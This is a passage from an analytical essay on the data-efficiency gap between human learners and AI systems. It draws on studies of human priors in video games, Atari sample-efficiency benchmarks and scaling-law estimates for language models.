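The figure of 10 bytes, or 80 bits, per fibre is probably too high. In 2006 Koch and colleagues measured signals from the retinas of guinea pigs and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second through its million or so fibres, which is only 10 bits for each. Our two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so the second eye might add a fifth to the total instead of doubling it. Training sets have meanwhile grown to as much as 40 trillion tokens. With these changes, the sum for a 12-year-old who has been awake for 200 million seconds is:

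vision: 12 million bits per second × 200 million seconds = 2,400 trillion bits

text: 40 trillion tokens × 4 bits = 160 trillion bits

The child comes out ahead by a factor of 15. The 4 bits are an estimate of how much information a token carries, assuming about one bit per letter. If we instead use the 16 bits it takes to store a token, the factor drops to about four.

Taken at face value, either number means that people have more data than the models, which reverses the gap. But 12 million bits a second is equivalent to three million tokens of text, or about twenty novels, every second, and a person looking at a wall doesn't learn nearly that much. Most of what the eye sends at any moment repeats what it sent a moment earlier, and the calculation removes the redundancy from the text but leaves most of it in the visual data. Patel's estimate of tens to hundreds of billions of sensory tokens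 by adulthood works out to roughly thirty to a few hundred tokens per waking second. These two ways of counting the same experience differ by a factor of ten thousand or more, so it would be unwise to rely much on either.

Blindness is a better test. Byrnes thinks that vision accounts for over 99 per cent of the data our senses send to the brain, though he notes that the right way to count is disputed. If he is right, a person born blind misses nearly all of that data. Yet Patel noted that blind people are no less intelligent than anyone else, and Byrnes says the same of deafblind people. (The best-known example, Helen Keller, could see and hear until she was 19 months old.) If losing almost all sensory data makes so little difference, the volume of that data can't be what makes up for the missing text.

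Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This argument seems weaker, because a deaf child whose parents are fluent signers may see about as much language as a hearing child hears.

The blindness argument also doesn't rule out that a small part of our sensory experience is very valuable. Frank suggests that the senses help by giving words something to refer to. A child, blind or sighted, can hear the word "cup" while holding one. A model that reads only text has to work out what a cup is from the words that appear around "cup".

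Children also have some control over what they experience. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, the language researcher Caroline Rowland describes them crawling towards new toys, exploring things with their hands and mouths, and pointing at whatever interests them. Adults respond to the pointing, often in simplified speech. All this probably helps children learn from fewer words. But a learner that seeks out useful samples really does need fewer of them, so children's curiosity partly explains the gap and is no reason to lower estimates of its size.

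### What evolution supplied

Another objection is that evolution already pretrained people over hundreds of millions of years. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so each letter carries two bits and the total is 750 megabytes. That is a quarter of the three gigabytes Patel allows, which makes his argument stronger. Only 1 or 2 per cent of the genome codes for proteins, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. Patel guesses that a leading model has about 5 trillion weights, which at two bytes each would fill 10 terabytes, or more than 10,000 genomes.

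So evolution can't have given us the equivalent of a leading model's weights. It could still have given us good assumptions, which may take up very little space. "Objects move as connected wholes" is one short sentence, but a learner who starts by assuming it can ignore a vast number of other ways a scene might change. Frank mentions the theory that infants are born with core knowledge of this kind, about objects, agents and events. Patel thinks evolution probably found good goals for the brain to learn towards, as well as good settings for learning, and he notes that the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone considers the goals more important. Goals might not take up much space either.

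The size of the genome therefore limits how much knowledge we could have inherited from evolution, but it is a poor guide to how much data that knowledge saves us. To measure this, researchers have taken people's assumptions away to see how much slower they get, and have given the assumptions to machines to see how much faster they get.

### Hiding familiar cues from people

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink slime, collects a key and takes it to a door. They recruited players online and didn't tell them the goal. They redrew the game in several ways to hide cues that people normally rely on, without changing the layout or the shortest route to the door. A different group of 120 people played each version.

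| Cue hidden from the players | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object is | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces one can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Which things are of the same kind | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All four | over 20 | 40 |

The researchers hid what the objects were by replacing them with plain coloured blocks. In the original game nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but with blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. The researchers hid where the objects were by covering the platforms with extra blocks that did nothing. This slowed players more than hiding what the objects were, so the general idea that a distinct thing is worth investigating seems to matter more than knowing that keys open doors. Babies appear to acquire these assumptions roughly in order of importance.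 They expect objects to hold together by about two months, group similar things by three to five months, and quickly recognise particular objects at 18 to 24 months.

When all four cues were hidden, people wandered almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing. Some said they could finish only by memorising the level. Those who gave up presumably included many of the slowest players, so the true slowdown may be larger than elevenfold.

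To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to look at, the researchers tested a reinforcement learning program on a smaller version, because the full game was too hard for any such program at the time. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to the program, which had never had assumptions about these things. It took nearly twice as long when things of the same kind no longer looked alike. The type of network it used has a built-in assumption that similar patterns mean similar things.

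In the smaller game, forty people finished the normal version in about 3,000 actions, while the program needed about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. Another forty people, playing with unfamiliar textures, needed 6,500, which lowers the ratio to about 600. The comparison favors the program, because it received an extra reward for exploring and its average left out runs that never succeeded. A more standard algorithm hadn't come close to succeeding after 10 million steps.

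Prior knowledge can also hurt players' scores. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around the two characters. The players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Giving human assumptions to a program

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) compared their program, EMPA, with 300 people on 90 simple video games. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so the human players couldn't guess what anything was from how it looked, but they still usually worked out a game within several hundred actions.

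EMPA begins with the assumption that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that objects affect each other when they touch, and that running out of some kind of object wins or loses the game. It considers fourteen types of interaction, such as destroying, teleporting and collecting. Its task is to find the set of rules that best explains what it has seen so far, using Bayes' rule:

P(rules | play) ∝ P(play | rules) × P(rules)

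The probability of a set of rules, given the play observed, is proportional to how well those rules predict the play, multiplied by how probable they were to begin with. EMPA treats all the rule sets it can express as equally probable at the start, so most of its knowledge about games lies in which rules it can express. Even with only ten kinds of object, there are more than 10^37 possible games. EMPA narrows them down by planning to bring together objects it has never seen touch and learning from each collision. It then uses the most probable rules to simulate moves and search for a way to win.

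The researchers scored each player's learning efficiency as:

(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels in 500 steps scores 0.01, about 3,000 times as much as one who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps. EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games and did better than people on about two thirds of them. DDQN, an improved version of the DQN program that learned Atari games, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, more than 1,000 times on 45, and more than 10,000 times on 22. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. People and EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, whereas DDQN took 250,000 steps to finish two and had not solved the third after a million.

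So a good set of assumptions can improve sample efficiency by a factor of a thousand or more, which makes it much more plausible that evolution and childhood explain a large part of the gap. But EMPA received a list of objects and their positions, while people have to pick them out from the screen. It also wrote its rules in a subset of the language used to write the games. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that it might do less well in a world that didn't match its assumptions so closely. Interactions in real kitchens and offices aren't limited to a fixed list of fourteen. Human assumptions work in an enormous range of places, and nobody has shown that a list written by hand can do the same.

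### Starting people and networks from the same place

A network can also get its prior from earlier training, as people do from earlier life. In *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) tried to teach people and pretrained networks in the same way. They used software that imitates biological growth to create three families of strange three-dimensional objects, called Lauz, Puns and Eulf. Twelve people sorted 36 training pictures into these families, seeing each picture for 300 milliseconds and learning after each answer whether they were right. They then sorted 51 new pictures without feedback. They did this six times, with the same training pictures and a new test set in each round.

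Six networks got the same pictures and feedback as the people. All six had already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, as a rough stand-in for a human lifetime of looking at things. In the final round, people classified 75 per cent of the new pictures correctly. In their best rounds, the three older networks averaged 75 per cent and the three newer ones 83 per cent. People and networks gained about the same amount of accuracy per training picture.

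Throughout learning, people did about equally well on the training pictures and the new ones, with an average difference of 0.2 percentage points. For the networks, the difference was between 5 and 26 points, because they first learned details of the training pictures and only later something that carried over to new ones. Huber and colleagues call this a generalisation lag. Neither a network's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted how large the lag was.

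This study is small, and some of its methods favour one side. The researchers excluded five of the twelve people, four of them because they showed no clear sign of learning, which favours people. Counting each network's best round favours the networks, and the 300-millisecond viewing time may have put people at a disadvantage. Other studies of vision have favoured people more clearly. Huber and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emin Orhan, which found that networks learning from unlabelled images needed orders of magnitude more visual experience than people to recognise objects in realistic scenes. Still, a pretrained network learned three new categories from 36 pictures about as well as a person did, so networks don't always need thousands of examples to learn something new.

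The amount of data AI companies need for each professional skill is harder to explain, because their models have already read most of the internet. *The data black hole at the center of AI* cites job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, which supply expert-written training data. The two companies recruit specialists to turn old files into polished Word documents and lawyers to write realistic securities filings. This industry earns billions of dollars a year. Patel also observes that a person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough to make robots good at complex, open-ended work.

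The robot example is an unfair comparison because the person at the controls has decades of practice with their own hands and supplies all the judgement. The job advertisements are better evidence, but they show how much data companies use, which may be more than their models need. A company that can afford ten thousand examples has little reason to find out whether fifty would have produced an acceptable result. It also wants the model to be reliable for millions of customers with slightly different requests, and the last few percentage points of reliability may take most of the data. But companies wouldn't spend billions on examples if a handful worked nearly as well. The gap is probably real and perhaps large, but nobody has measured it by having people and models learn the same professional skill to the same standard.

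### The gap that remains

The gap can almost disappear on a narrow task when both learners start with suitable knowledge. Huber and colleagues' result implies a human-machine data ratio of about 1, and EMPA's ratio was between 0.1 and 10 on most of its games.

For games without such a start, we can roughly correct the ratio of 1,300 from Dubey and colleagues. Hiding all four cues in the larger game slowed people down about elevenfold. If the same happened in the smaller game, people would need about 33,000 actions, and the program's 4 million would be about 120 times as many. Those players would still know about gravity, arrow keys and what a game is, so a completely fair ratio would be even lower.

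The gap is least certain for language. If only words count, models trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens have had 75,000 to 200,000 times as much data as Patel's adult. Adding 10 billion tokens for sensory experience, the low end of Patel's estimate, lowers the ratio to between 1,500 and 4,000. Adding 100 billion lowers it to between 150 and 400. The example of blind people suggests that the lowest ratios give too much weight to sensory experience. The highest ratios overstate the models' inefficiency, because the models learn far more from their text than any adult knows and their developers had little reason to save data.

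A fair estimate of the gap ranges from a factor of about 1, for a narrow task with a well-prepared learner, to a factor of between several hundred and several tens of thousands, for learning language from scratch.

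## Learning games from scratch

The second premise is that the gap will persist until someone makes a breakthrough. Atari games are a good way to test this because researchers have trained programs on the same few dozen games since 2015, counting every frame, and have compared them with human scores that have barely changed.

### The Frostbite challenge

Lake and colleagues singled out the game Frostbite in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, first released in 2016. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, then must enter it before time runs out. Only jumps onto white floes add to the igloo, and each floe turns blue once the player lands on it. The player can also collect fish and must avoid bears and geese. Because the floes never stop moving, a good player has to plan several jumps ahead.

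DQN, the 2015 Atari program, trained on 200 million frames of Frostbite, or about 924 hours of play. The professional gamer in the comparison had practised for about two hours. DQN had nearly 500 times as much experience, and it also revisited each frame about eight times. It scored less than 10 per cent of the professional's score.

Improved versions of DQN soon reached 83 and 96 per cent, but they still learned slowly. The version that reached 83 per cent scored less than 3.5 per cent after two hours, 19 per cent after 116 hours and 46 per cent after 231 hours. Random play gets about 1.5 per cent. These figures come from a strict test, designed so that a program can't do well by memorising one long sequence of moves. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that programs had learned faster or scored higher on other tests.

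Two members of the team, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, also tried the game after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Ullman scored 7,810 points after 15 minutes of practice, and Tenenbaum scored 6,710 after no more than 20, compared with the professional's average of 4,335. This was an informal experiment on two clever people who had an argument to support, but it suggests that two hours is a generous allowance for a person.

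When a reviewer objected that DQN lacked the prior knowledge people bring to a new game, Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. So the Frostbite comparison tested prior knowledge as well as learning algorithms. It is still useful for measuring change, because the professional's score is fixed and new programs still start from scratch.

### How fast the need for data fell

To measure progress across many games, researchers put every score on a common scale:

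human-normalized score = (program − random play) / (person − random play)

A program that plays at random gets 0, and one that matches the person gets 1.

Dorner collected published training curves, which plot a program's score against the number of frames it has played. From each curve, Dorner read how many frames the program needed to match an older program's median score over 57 Atari games. Judging by the best result available at each date, sample efficiency had doubled about every 11 months when the older program was DQN, and every 10 to 18 months when it was one of three stronger programs.

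Progress was at least as fast in continuous control, where a program learns to move a simulated body, such as a two-legged walker. The doubling time averaged 11 months when the program received the body's exact position and speed, and 5 months when it worked from images.

This would have been easy to miss at the time, because the most famous systems used more data every year. Between 2015 and 2020, the largest amount of training on a single Atari game rose from 200 million frames to 90 billion, or about 48 years of play. Dorner estimates that roughly half of the improvement in record scores came from using more samples. The rest came from better algorithms and more computation.

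Sample efficiency improved partly because researchers began trying to improve it. Simulators can produce frames easily, so early researchers had little reason to use fewer of them. When other researchers retuned Rainbow, a 2017 descendant of DQN, to learn from little data, its efficiency improved more than tenfold, mainly because it updated its network more often. This weakens any argument that treated the early figures as a limit on what neural networks could do.

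It also makes the trend a poor guide to the future, since researchers can make such easy gains only once. Dorner adds that progress nearly stopped in 2016, that published curves are noisy, and that nobody counts the samples researchers use while developing a program. Results from simulated bodies may also not carry over to real robots. If the trend for one walking task had continued, a program would have learned the task from a single sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible.

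### How programs learn more from each frame

If sample efficiency doubled every 11 months, DQN's 924 hours would shrink to two in about eight years, but it took less than seven. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which played each of 26 games for two hours. Its median score was 1.09, against 0.96 for DQN with 500 times as much data, although DQN had the higher mean. The comparison somewhat favours EfficientZero because the 26 games exclude those that are hardest to explore.

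EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, the 2019 program that learns a world model and plans with it. It works roughly like this:

1. It plays the game and keeps a recording.
2. It trains a network to turn each screen into a list of numbers, and to predict how a given action will change that list and what reward will follow.
3. Before each move, it uses the network to imagine various sequences of actions. It spends most of its effort on the promising ones and picks a move that leads somewhere good.
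4. It trains itself to choose that move straight away next time, so that its next search starts from better guesses.
5. It goes back to old recordings and re-evaluates them with its current model.

MuZero already did most of this, but its median score after two hours of play was only 0.23. Its world model learned mainly from rewards, and a game can go a long time without giving any. Ye and colleagues therefore trained the model to make its predicted list of numbers match the one it computed from the next real screen. Each frame then provided hundreds of numbers to learn from, even when there was no reward. Without this change, EfficientZero's median fell from 1.09 to 0.34.

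EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over the next few steps, rather than exactly when a reward will arrive. In Pong, a player who stands still will clearly miss the ball, but it is hard to tell on which frame the point will be lost. Without the total-reward prediction, the median score was 0.55.

The remaining change corrects for old recordings, in which the program played worse than it does now. If it reached a strong position and then blundered, the recording makes the position look bad. EfficientZero counts only the first few recorded rewards after the position, fewer for older recordings, and runs a new search to estimate how well it would now do from that point on. Without this change, the median score was 0.84.

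*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to continuous control and reduced the computation needed for search. It also relies more on imagined play when it re-evaluates old recordings, but early in training, when the world model is still unreliable, it uses the rewards it actually received.

The Dreamer programs practise inside a world model, as SimPLe did, and need no search when they play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, which handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, and did so within 100 million steps, whereas an experienced person needs about 20 minutes. Its successor, Dreamer 4, used a hundredth as much data as an earlier program that imitated people, but it didn't start from scratch, because it learned from about 2,500 hours of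 recorded human play. Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4's world model has a short memory and loses track of what the player is carrying.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, which does no planning and is built mostly from existing parts. Its network is much larger than DQN's and is updated eight times for every step of play, whereas DQN made one update every four steps. A large network trained so intensively on so little data tends to overfit to its earliest experiences. To prevent this, BBF regularly resets its final layers and moves the earlier ones halfway towards random values, then relearns from its recordings. Like EfficientZero, it learns to predict its own future internal states, but only because this training helps it interpret the screen.

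### The two-hour Atari test

All these programs except Dreamer 4 have been evaluated on Atari 100k, a two-hour test on 26 games. The table gives their human-normalized scores.

| Program | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 |

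On average, EfficientZero V2 does more than twice as well as a professional with the same amount of practice, but it beats the professional on only 15 of the 26 games.

The mean is high because a few games suit machines extremely well. In Breakout, which rewards fast and tireless reactions, EfficientZero V2 scores almost 14 times the human level. Breakout and four other games account for two thirds of its total score. (The scores that Wang and colleagues list for each game give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, slightly different from their headline figures.) If we counted every score above the human level as 1, the mean would fall to 0.66.

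The median also hides failures because, with 26 games, it depends only on the two middle scores. A program could score nothing on twelve games without lowering it. EfficientZero V2 scores below the human on eleven games, and on ten of those it gets less than 35 per cent of the way from random play to the human score.

Other programs do better on some of these, but on nine games the professional beats every one of the nine programs that Wang and colleagues list:

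| Game | Professional | Best program | Share of the way from random play to the professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 29.6 | 26.7 | 90% |
| BattleZone | 37,188 | 24,460 | 63% |
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 2,385 | 54% |
| Hero | 30,826 | 11,161 | 34% |
| Ms Pacman | 6,952 | 2,251 | 29% |
| Alien | 7,128 | 1,558 | 19% |
| Amidar | 1,720 | 245 | 14% |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 5% |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 882 | 1% |

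Several of these games require a long series of correct actions before they give much reward, which is especially hard for a program without human assumptions about games.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Programs have since beaten the professional at Freeway. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the far side, so random play almost never earns a point, and EfficientZero V2 scored zero. *Simulus* (2025) lists three programs that beat the professional's score of 29.6, the best with 33.3.

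No program has yet matched the professional on the other eight games with two hours of play. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) combined five copies of BBF and averaged their outputs. The ensemble scored higher than a single BBF on 15 of the 26 games, but it scored below the professional on all eight and below a single BBF on Frostbite. The highest two-hour Frostbite score is 3,377, which *DyMoDreamer* (2025) lists for DreamerV3. That is 78 per cent of the professional's score, although Wang and colleagues give the same program only 909.

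Average scores have stalled too. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still lists EfficientZero V2 as the record holder, and the best newer programs that don't use search have mean scores of about 1.6. The stall is hard to interpret. The easy gains may have run out, or many of the people who might have found further gains may now work on language models.

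Programs do master Frostbite with more time. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DreamerV3 scored 5,183 after about 46 hours of play, and a simpler program called MR.Q scored 4,561. When Lake and colleagues wrote, machines needed more than 460 times as much Frostbite play as people. These scores lower that ratio to 23 or less, though the two tests had somewhat different rules. With Ullman and Tenenbaum's figure of about 15 minutes of human practice, the ratio is still about 185.

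Programs need far more practice on the hardest games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents a program that passed the human score on all 57 standard games within 390 million frames, where an earlier one had needed 78 billion. Even so, 390 million frames is 1,800 hours of play, about 900 times as long as the professional practised.

So the second premise was wrong about most of these games and has so far been right about the rest. The gap on the typical game closed within seven years, without anything most people would call a breakthrough. BBF got similar results without planning in a learned world model, which weakens the case that learning such models was the breakthrough.

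A program can match a person's score on a fixed game without learning what a person learns, so sample efficiency on that game doesn't measure how well the program adapts to changes. Lake and colleagues predicted that changing how a game looked would ruin DQN's play, and pointed out that a person could switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports tests on modified games. Programs that scored around 300 on ordinary Frostbite, already a poor result, scored about 10 or less when the researchers moved the ice floes. In Freeway, some programs that crossed the road more than 30 times in normal traffic couldn't cross it at all when every car stood still.

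### What the savings cost in computation

All these methods save samples by doing more computation on each one. EfficientZero needs two hours of play per game, but then eight and a half hours of training on four graphics processors and about 512 processor cores. Schwarzer and colleagues trained BBF in ten hours on half of one graphics processor. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports training times for two world models on a single consumer graphics card. DreamerV3 takes about four hours per game, and DIAMOND, which generates detailed images of its imagined play, takes about 150. Dreamer 4, another world model, trained on between 256 and 1,024 of Google's specialised AI chips.

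Further gains in sample efficiency are taking increasing amounts of computation. Feigenbaum and colleagues measured their programs by averaging the middle half of all scores. Their five-part version of BBF raised this average from 0.84 to 0.96 but used eight times as much computation. Making BBF's network five times as wide used 14 times as much and lowered the average to 0.72.

BBF partly makes up for having fewer new frames by reusing each one more often. DQN went over each of its 924 hours about eight times, or roughly 7,400 hours in total. BBF makes 32 times as many updates per step, with batches of the same size, so it goes over its two hours about 250 times, or roughly 470 hours in total. Even with repeats included, BBF learned from about a sixteenth as much experience as DQN.

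## Whether training has come to need less data

Atari programs came to need less play because researchers set out to reduce it and were willing to use more computation to do so. Developers of language models had plenty of text, but computation was expensive, so they economised on that instead, and the largest known training sets grew from GPT-3's 500 billion tokens in 2020 to about 40 trillion in 2025.

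That growth doesn't prove that models need more data than they used to, because the newer ones can also do far more. To test this, we would have to hold performance fixed and see whether the number of tokens needed to reach it falls from year to year. Most studies hold performance fixed but measure computation instead of tokens.

### Savings in computation and savings in data

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained newer networks just until they matched the ImageNet accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the current wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019, reaching that accuracy took 44 times less computation than it had in 2012.

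The saving in computation had two parts. The best network needed 22 times fewer passes over the training pictures, a reduction labelled data efficiency in the paper, and half as much computation for each pass. But every network had the same 1.28 million pictures to learn from, and only the number of pictures presented, counting repeats, fell, from about 115 million to about 5 million. The experiment didn't test whether the newer networks could manage with a smaller collection.

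The two parts didn't always improve together. GoogleNet needed one-eleventh as many passes as AlexNet but more than two and a half times as much computation for each one. The overall saving also depends on how much of AlexNet's training is counted. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if we count only those 62, the overall saving is 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

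Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to estimate separately how much better algorithms had reduced the need for computation and for data on the same task. They modelled a network's accuracy as the product of two quantities, one that rises with computation and one that rises with the number of training images. Each could also rise with the calendar year, to capture the effect of better algorithms. They estimated that a year of better algorithms had the effect of doubling the computation but increasing the data by only 38 per cent. Ideas that saved computation explained between 4 and 11 times as much of the improvement in accuracy as ideas that saved data.

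So progress in vision seems mostly to have saved computation, but the estimate for data is very uncertain. Its 95 per cent range runs from a loss of 47 per cent a year to a gain of 134 per cent, so data efficiency might have been getting worse or more than doubling every year. Several of the best-known networks trained on the same number of pictures, which makes the effect of data hard to estimate.

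Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did something similar for text. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which better algorithms make a model act as if it were larger or had read more:

loss = A / (N × size gain)^a + B / (D × data gain)^b

The computation needed to train a model is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, so an algorithm that halves the tokens needed also halves the computation. The efficiency gains for both weights and tokens grow by a constant percentage each year. Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months.

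In principle, all of that saving could be in data. The central estimates lean that way, implying that the data needed for a given loss halved about every nine months, while the size gain would take more than a decade to double. But neither estimate was statistically significant by itself. In repeated fits, one rose whenever the other fell, and only their total was stable. The method also can't show whether models learned more from the same text or were trained on better text. The vision study leans towards savings in computation and the language study towards savings in data, but neither is strong enough to settle the matter.

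One well-understood advance saved computation by using more data. Before 2022, developers built models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 1.7 tokens per weight. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments showed that a smaller model trained on more text would perform better for the same computation. Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights as its predecessor, Gopher, and was trained on more than four times as much text. Ho and colleagues estimate that this change cut the computation needed by up to a factor of four. A measure of efficiency based only on computation would therefore show a large gain, even though each model needed more data.

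*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, singles out that correction as important, along with the transformer's replacement of an older type of network, the LSTM, in 2017 and 2018. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, discusses experiments in which the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed about 6 times less computation than an LSTM in very small training runs and 26 times less in runs thirty times as large. Some of the progress that seems to come from many new ideas may therefore come from applying a couple of old ones at larger scale.

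Estimates of how much less computation training needs each year vary widely. Those Epoch AI collected range from 1.1 to 300 times less, including their margins of error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by Ho and others, estimates about six times less. According to Epoch AI, the paper's method puts many tests on one scale of capability, then separates the improvement due to more training computation from the improvement due to better software. "Software" here includes better data, so the sixfold figure can't show whether models have become better learners.

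### What the companies disclosed in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's codebase, which the company held back from training. Companies normally keep such figures secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models' losses and use them to inform shared safety standards.

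Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. Something about OpenAI's pretraining clearly improved, but the loss curve would look the same whether the cause was a larger model, more text, better text or a better learning algorithm.

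Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outside estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic has clarified that the operations figure includes reinforcement learning.

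This is strong evidence of compute efficiency, but it hardly limits how much data the training could have used. By the rule of 6 × N × D, 10^26 operations could train a model with 400 billion weights on about 40 trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion weights on about 170 trillion. (Many leading models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those count here.) A compute budget that is small by recent standards would still be enough to train on the largest datasets that Patel has in mind.

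None of these studies or disclosures measures how the number of tokens a language model needs to reach a fixed standard has changed from year to year, with the quality of the text held constant. Dorner could measure this for Atari because a frame of Pong was the same in 2020 as in 2015. Training text has changed too much for a similar comparison, and companies rarely publish what they use.

### How far a larger model could go

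In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that even an infinitely large model would cut the data needed by only a factor of about ten. This assumes that a company starts from the best balance between model size and amount of training text. In the Chinchilla formula, A / N^a is the size term and B / D^b is the data term.

Suppose a company has a fixed computing budget, so that doubling the model means halving the text. The best split is the one where a 1 per cent larger model and 1 per cent more text would lower the loss by the same amount. That happens when

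a × A / N^a = b × B / D^b

so the size term equals b/a times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term, which leaves room for the data term to grow by a factor of 1 + b/a. The company can then cut its data by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

DeepMind's 2022 constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, give an answer of 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 and corrected the constants to about 0.35 and 0.37, which give 7.

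Cutting the data a thousandfold would multiply the data term by 1,000^b, which is about 7 with the original constants and 12.5 with the corrected ones. Even an infinitely large model could offset only a 1.8-fold or 2.1-fold increase in that term, so on this curve no increase in model size could make up for the lost data.

Patel's result depends on the starting point. Developers often train small models on far more text than the optimal split, because small models are cheaper to run. The size term then makes up more of the loss, so enlarging the model saves more data. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens each, so putting the smallest and largest into the formula gives a rough idea of the range.

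| Change to the model | Data saved, 2022 constants | Data saved, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Optimally trained model made 20 times larger | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| Optimally trained model made infinitely large | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |
| Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights made infinitely large | 4.8 times | 11 times |
| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights made infinitely large | 55 times | 170 times |

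The first row is the most relevant to comparisons with people, because Patel puts the brain at about twenty times the size of a leading model, and a model that large would need roughly a quarter of the data. The saving in the last row is well above Patel's factor of ten, but only because the small model had read far more data than its performance required. Even a factor of 170 is much smaller than the factor of 75,000 between 15 trillion tokens and the number Patel attributes to an adult.

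The formula assumes a particular type of network reading ordinary text once. DeepMind fitted it to models with at most about 16 billion weights, so applying it to infinitely large ones is a very long extrapolation. The formula also treats the exponents as fixed, though small changes to them would have large effects. If b rose from 0.28 to 0.44 and B stayed the same, 200 million tokens would be about as useful as 15 trillion are under the original formula. Ho and colleagues tested versions of their model in which the exponents changed over time, and these fitted the historical record about as well as the version with fixed exponents. We therefore can't tell from past results whether better algorithms have already changed the exponents.

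In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern (2024) proposes training enormous networks on small, diverse and heavily filtered datasets, taking very large learning steps. Such a network would memorise little and perform badly until late in training, but might then settle into a solution that generalises as people do. One could test this by training a model with trillions of weights for relatively few steps. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely" to be right.

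### Learning more from a fixed amount of text

The simplest way to save text is to read it again. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), carried out about 400 training runs to see how much a repeated token is worth. They summarised the results in a formula:

value of the text = 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R / 15.4))

Training on the same text four times is worth 3.7 times as much as training on it once, nearly as good as using four times as much new text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.6 times as much as one, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times as much. Whether this counts as data efficiency depends on whether repeats count as samples. A company running out of text would say they don't, but someone comparing models with children might say they do.

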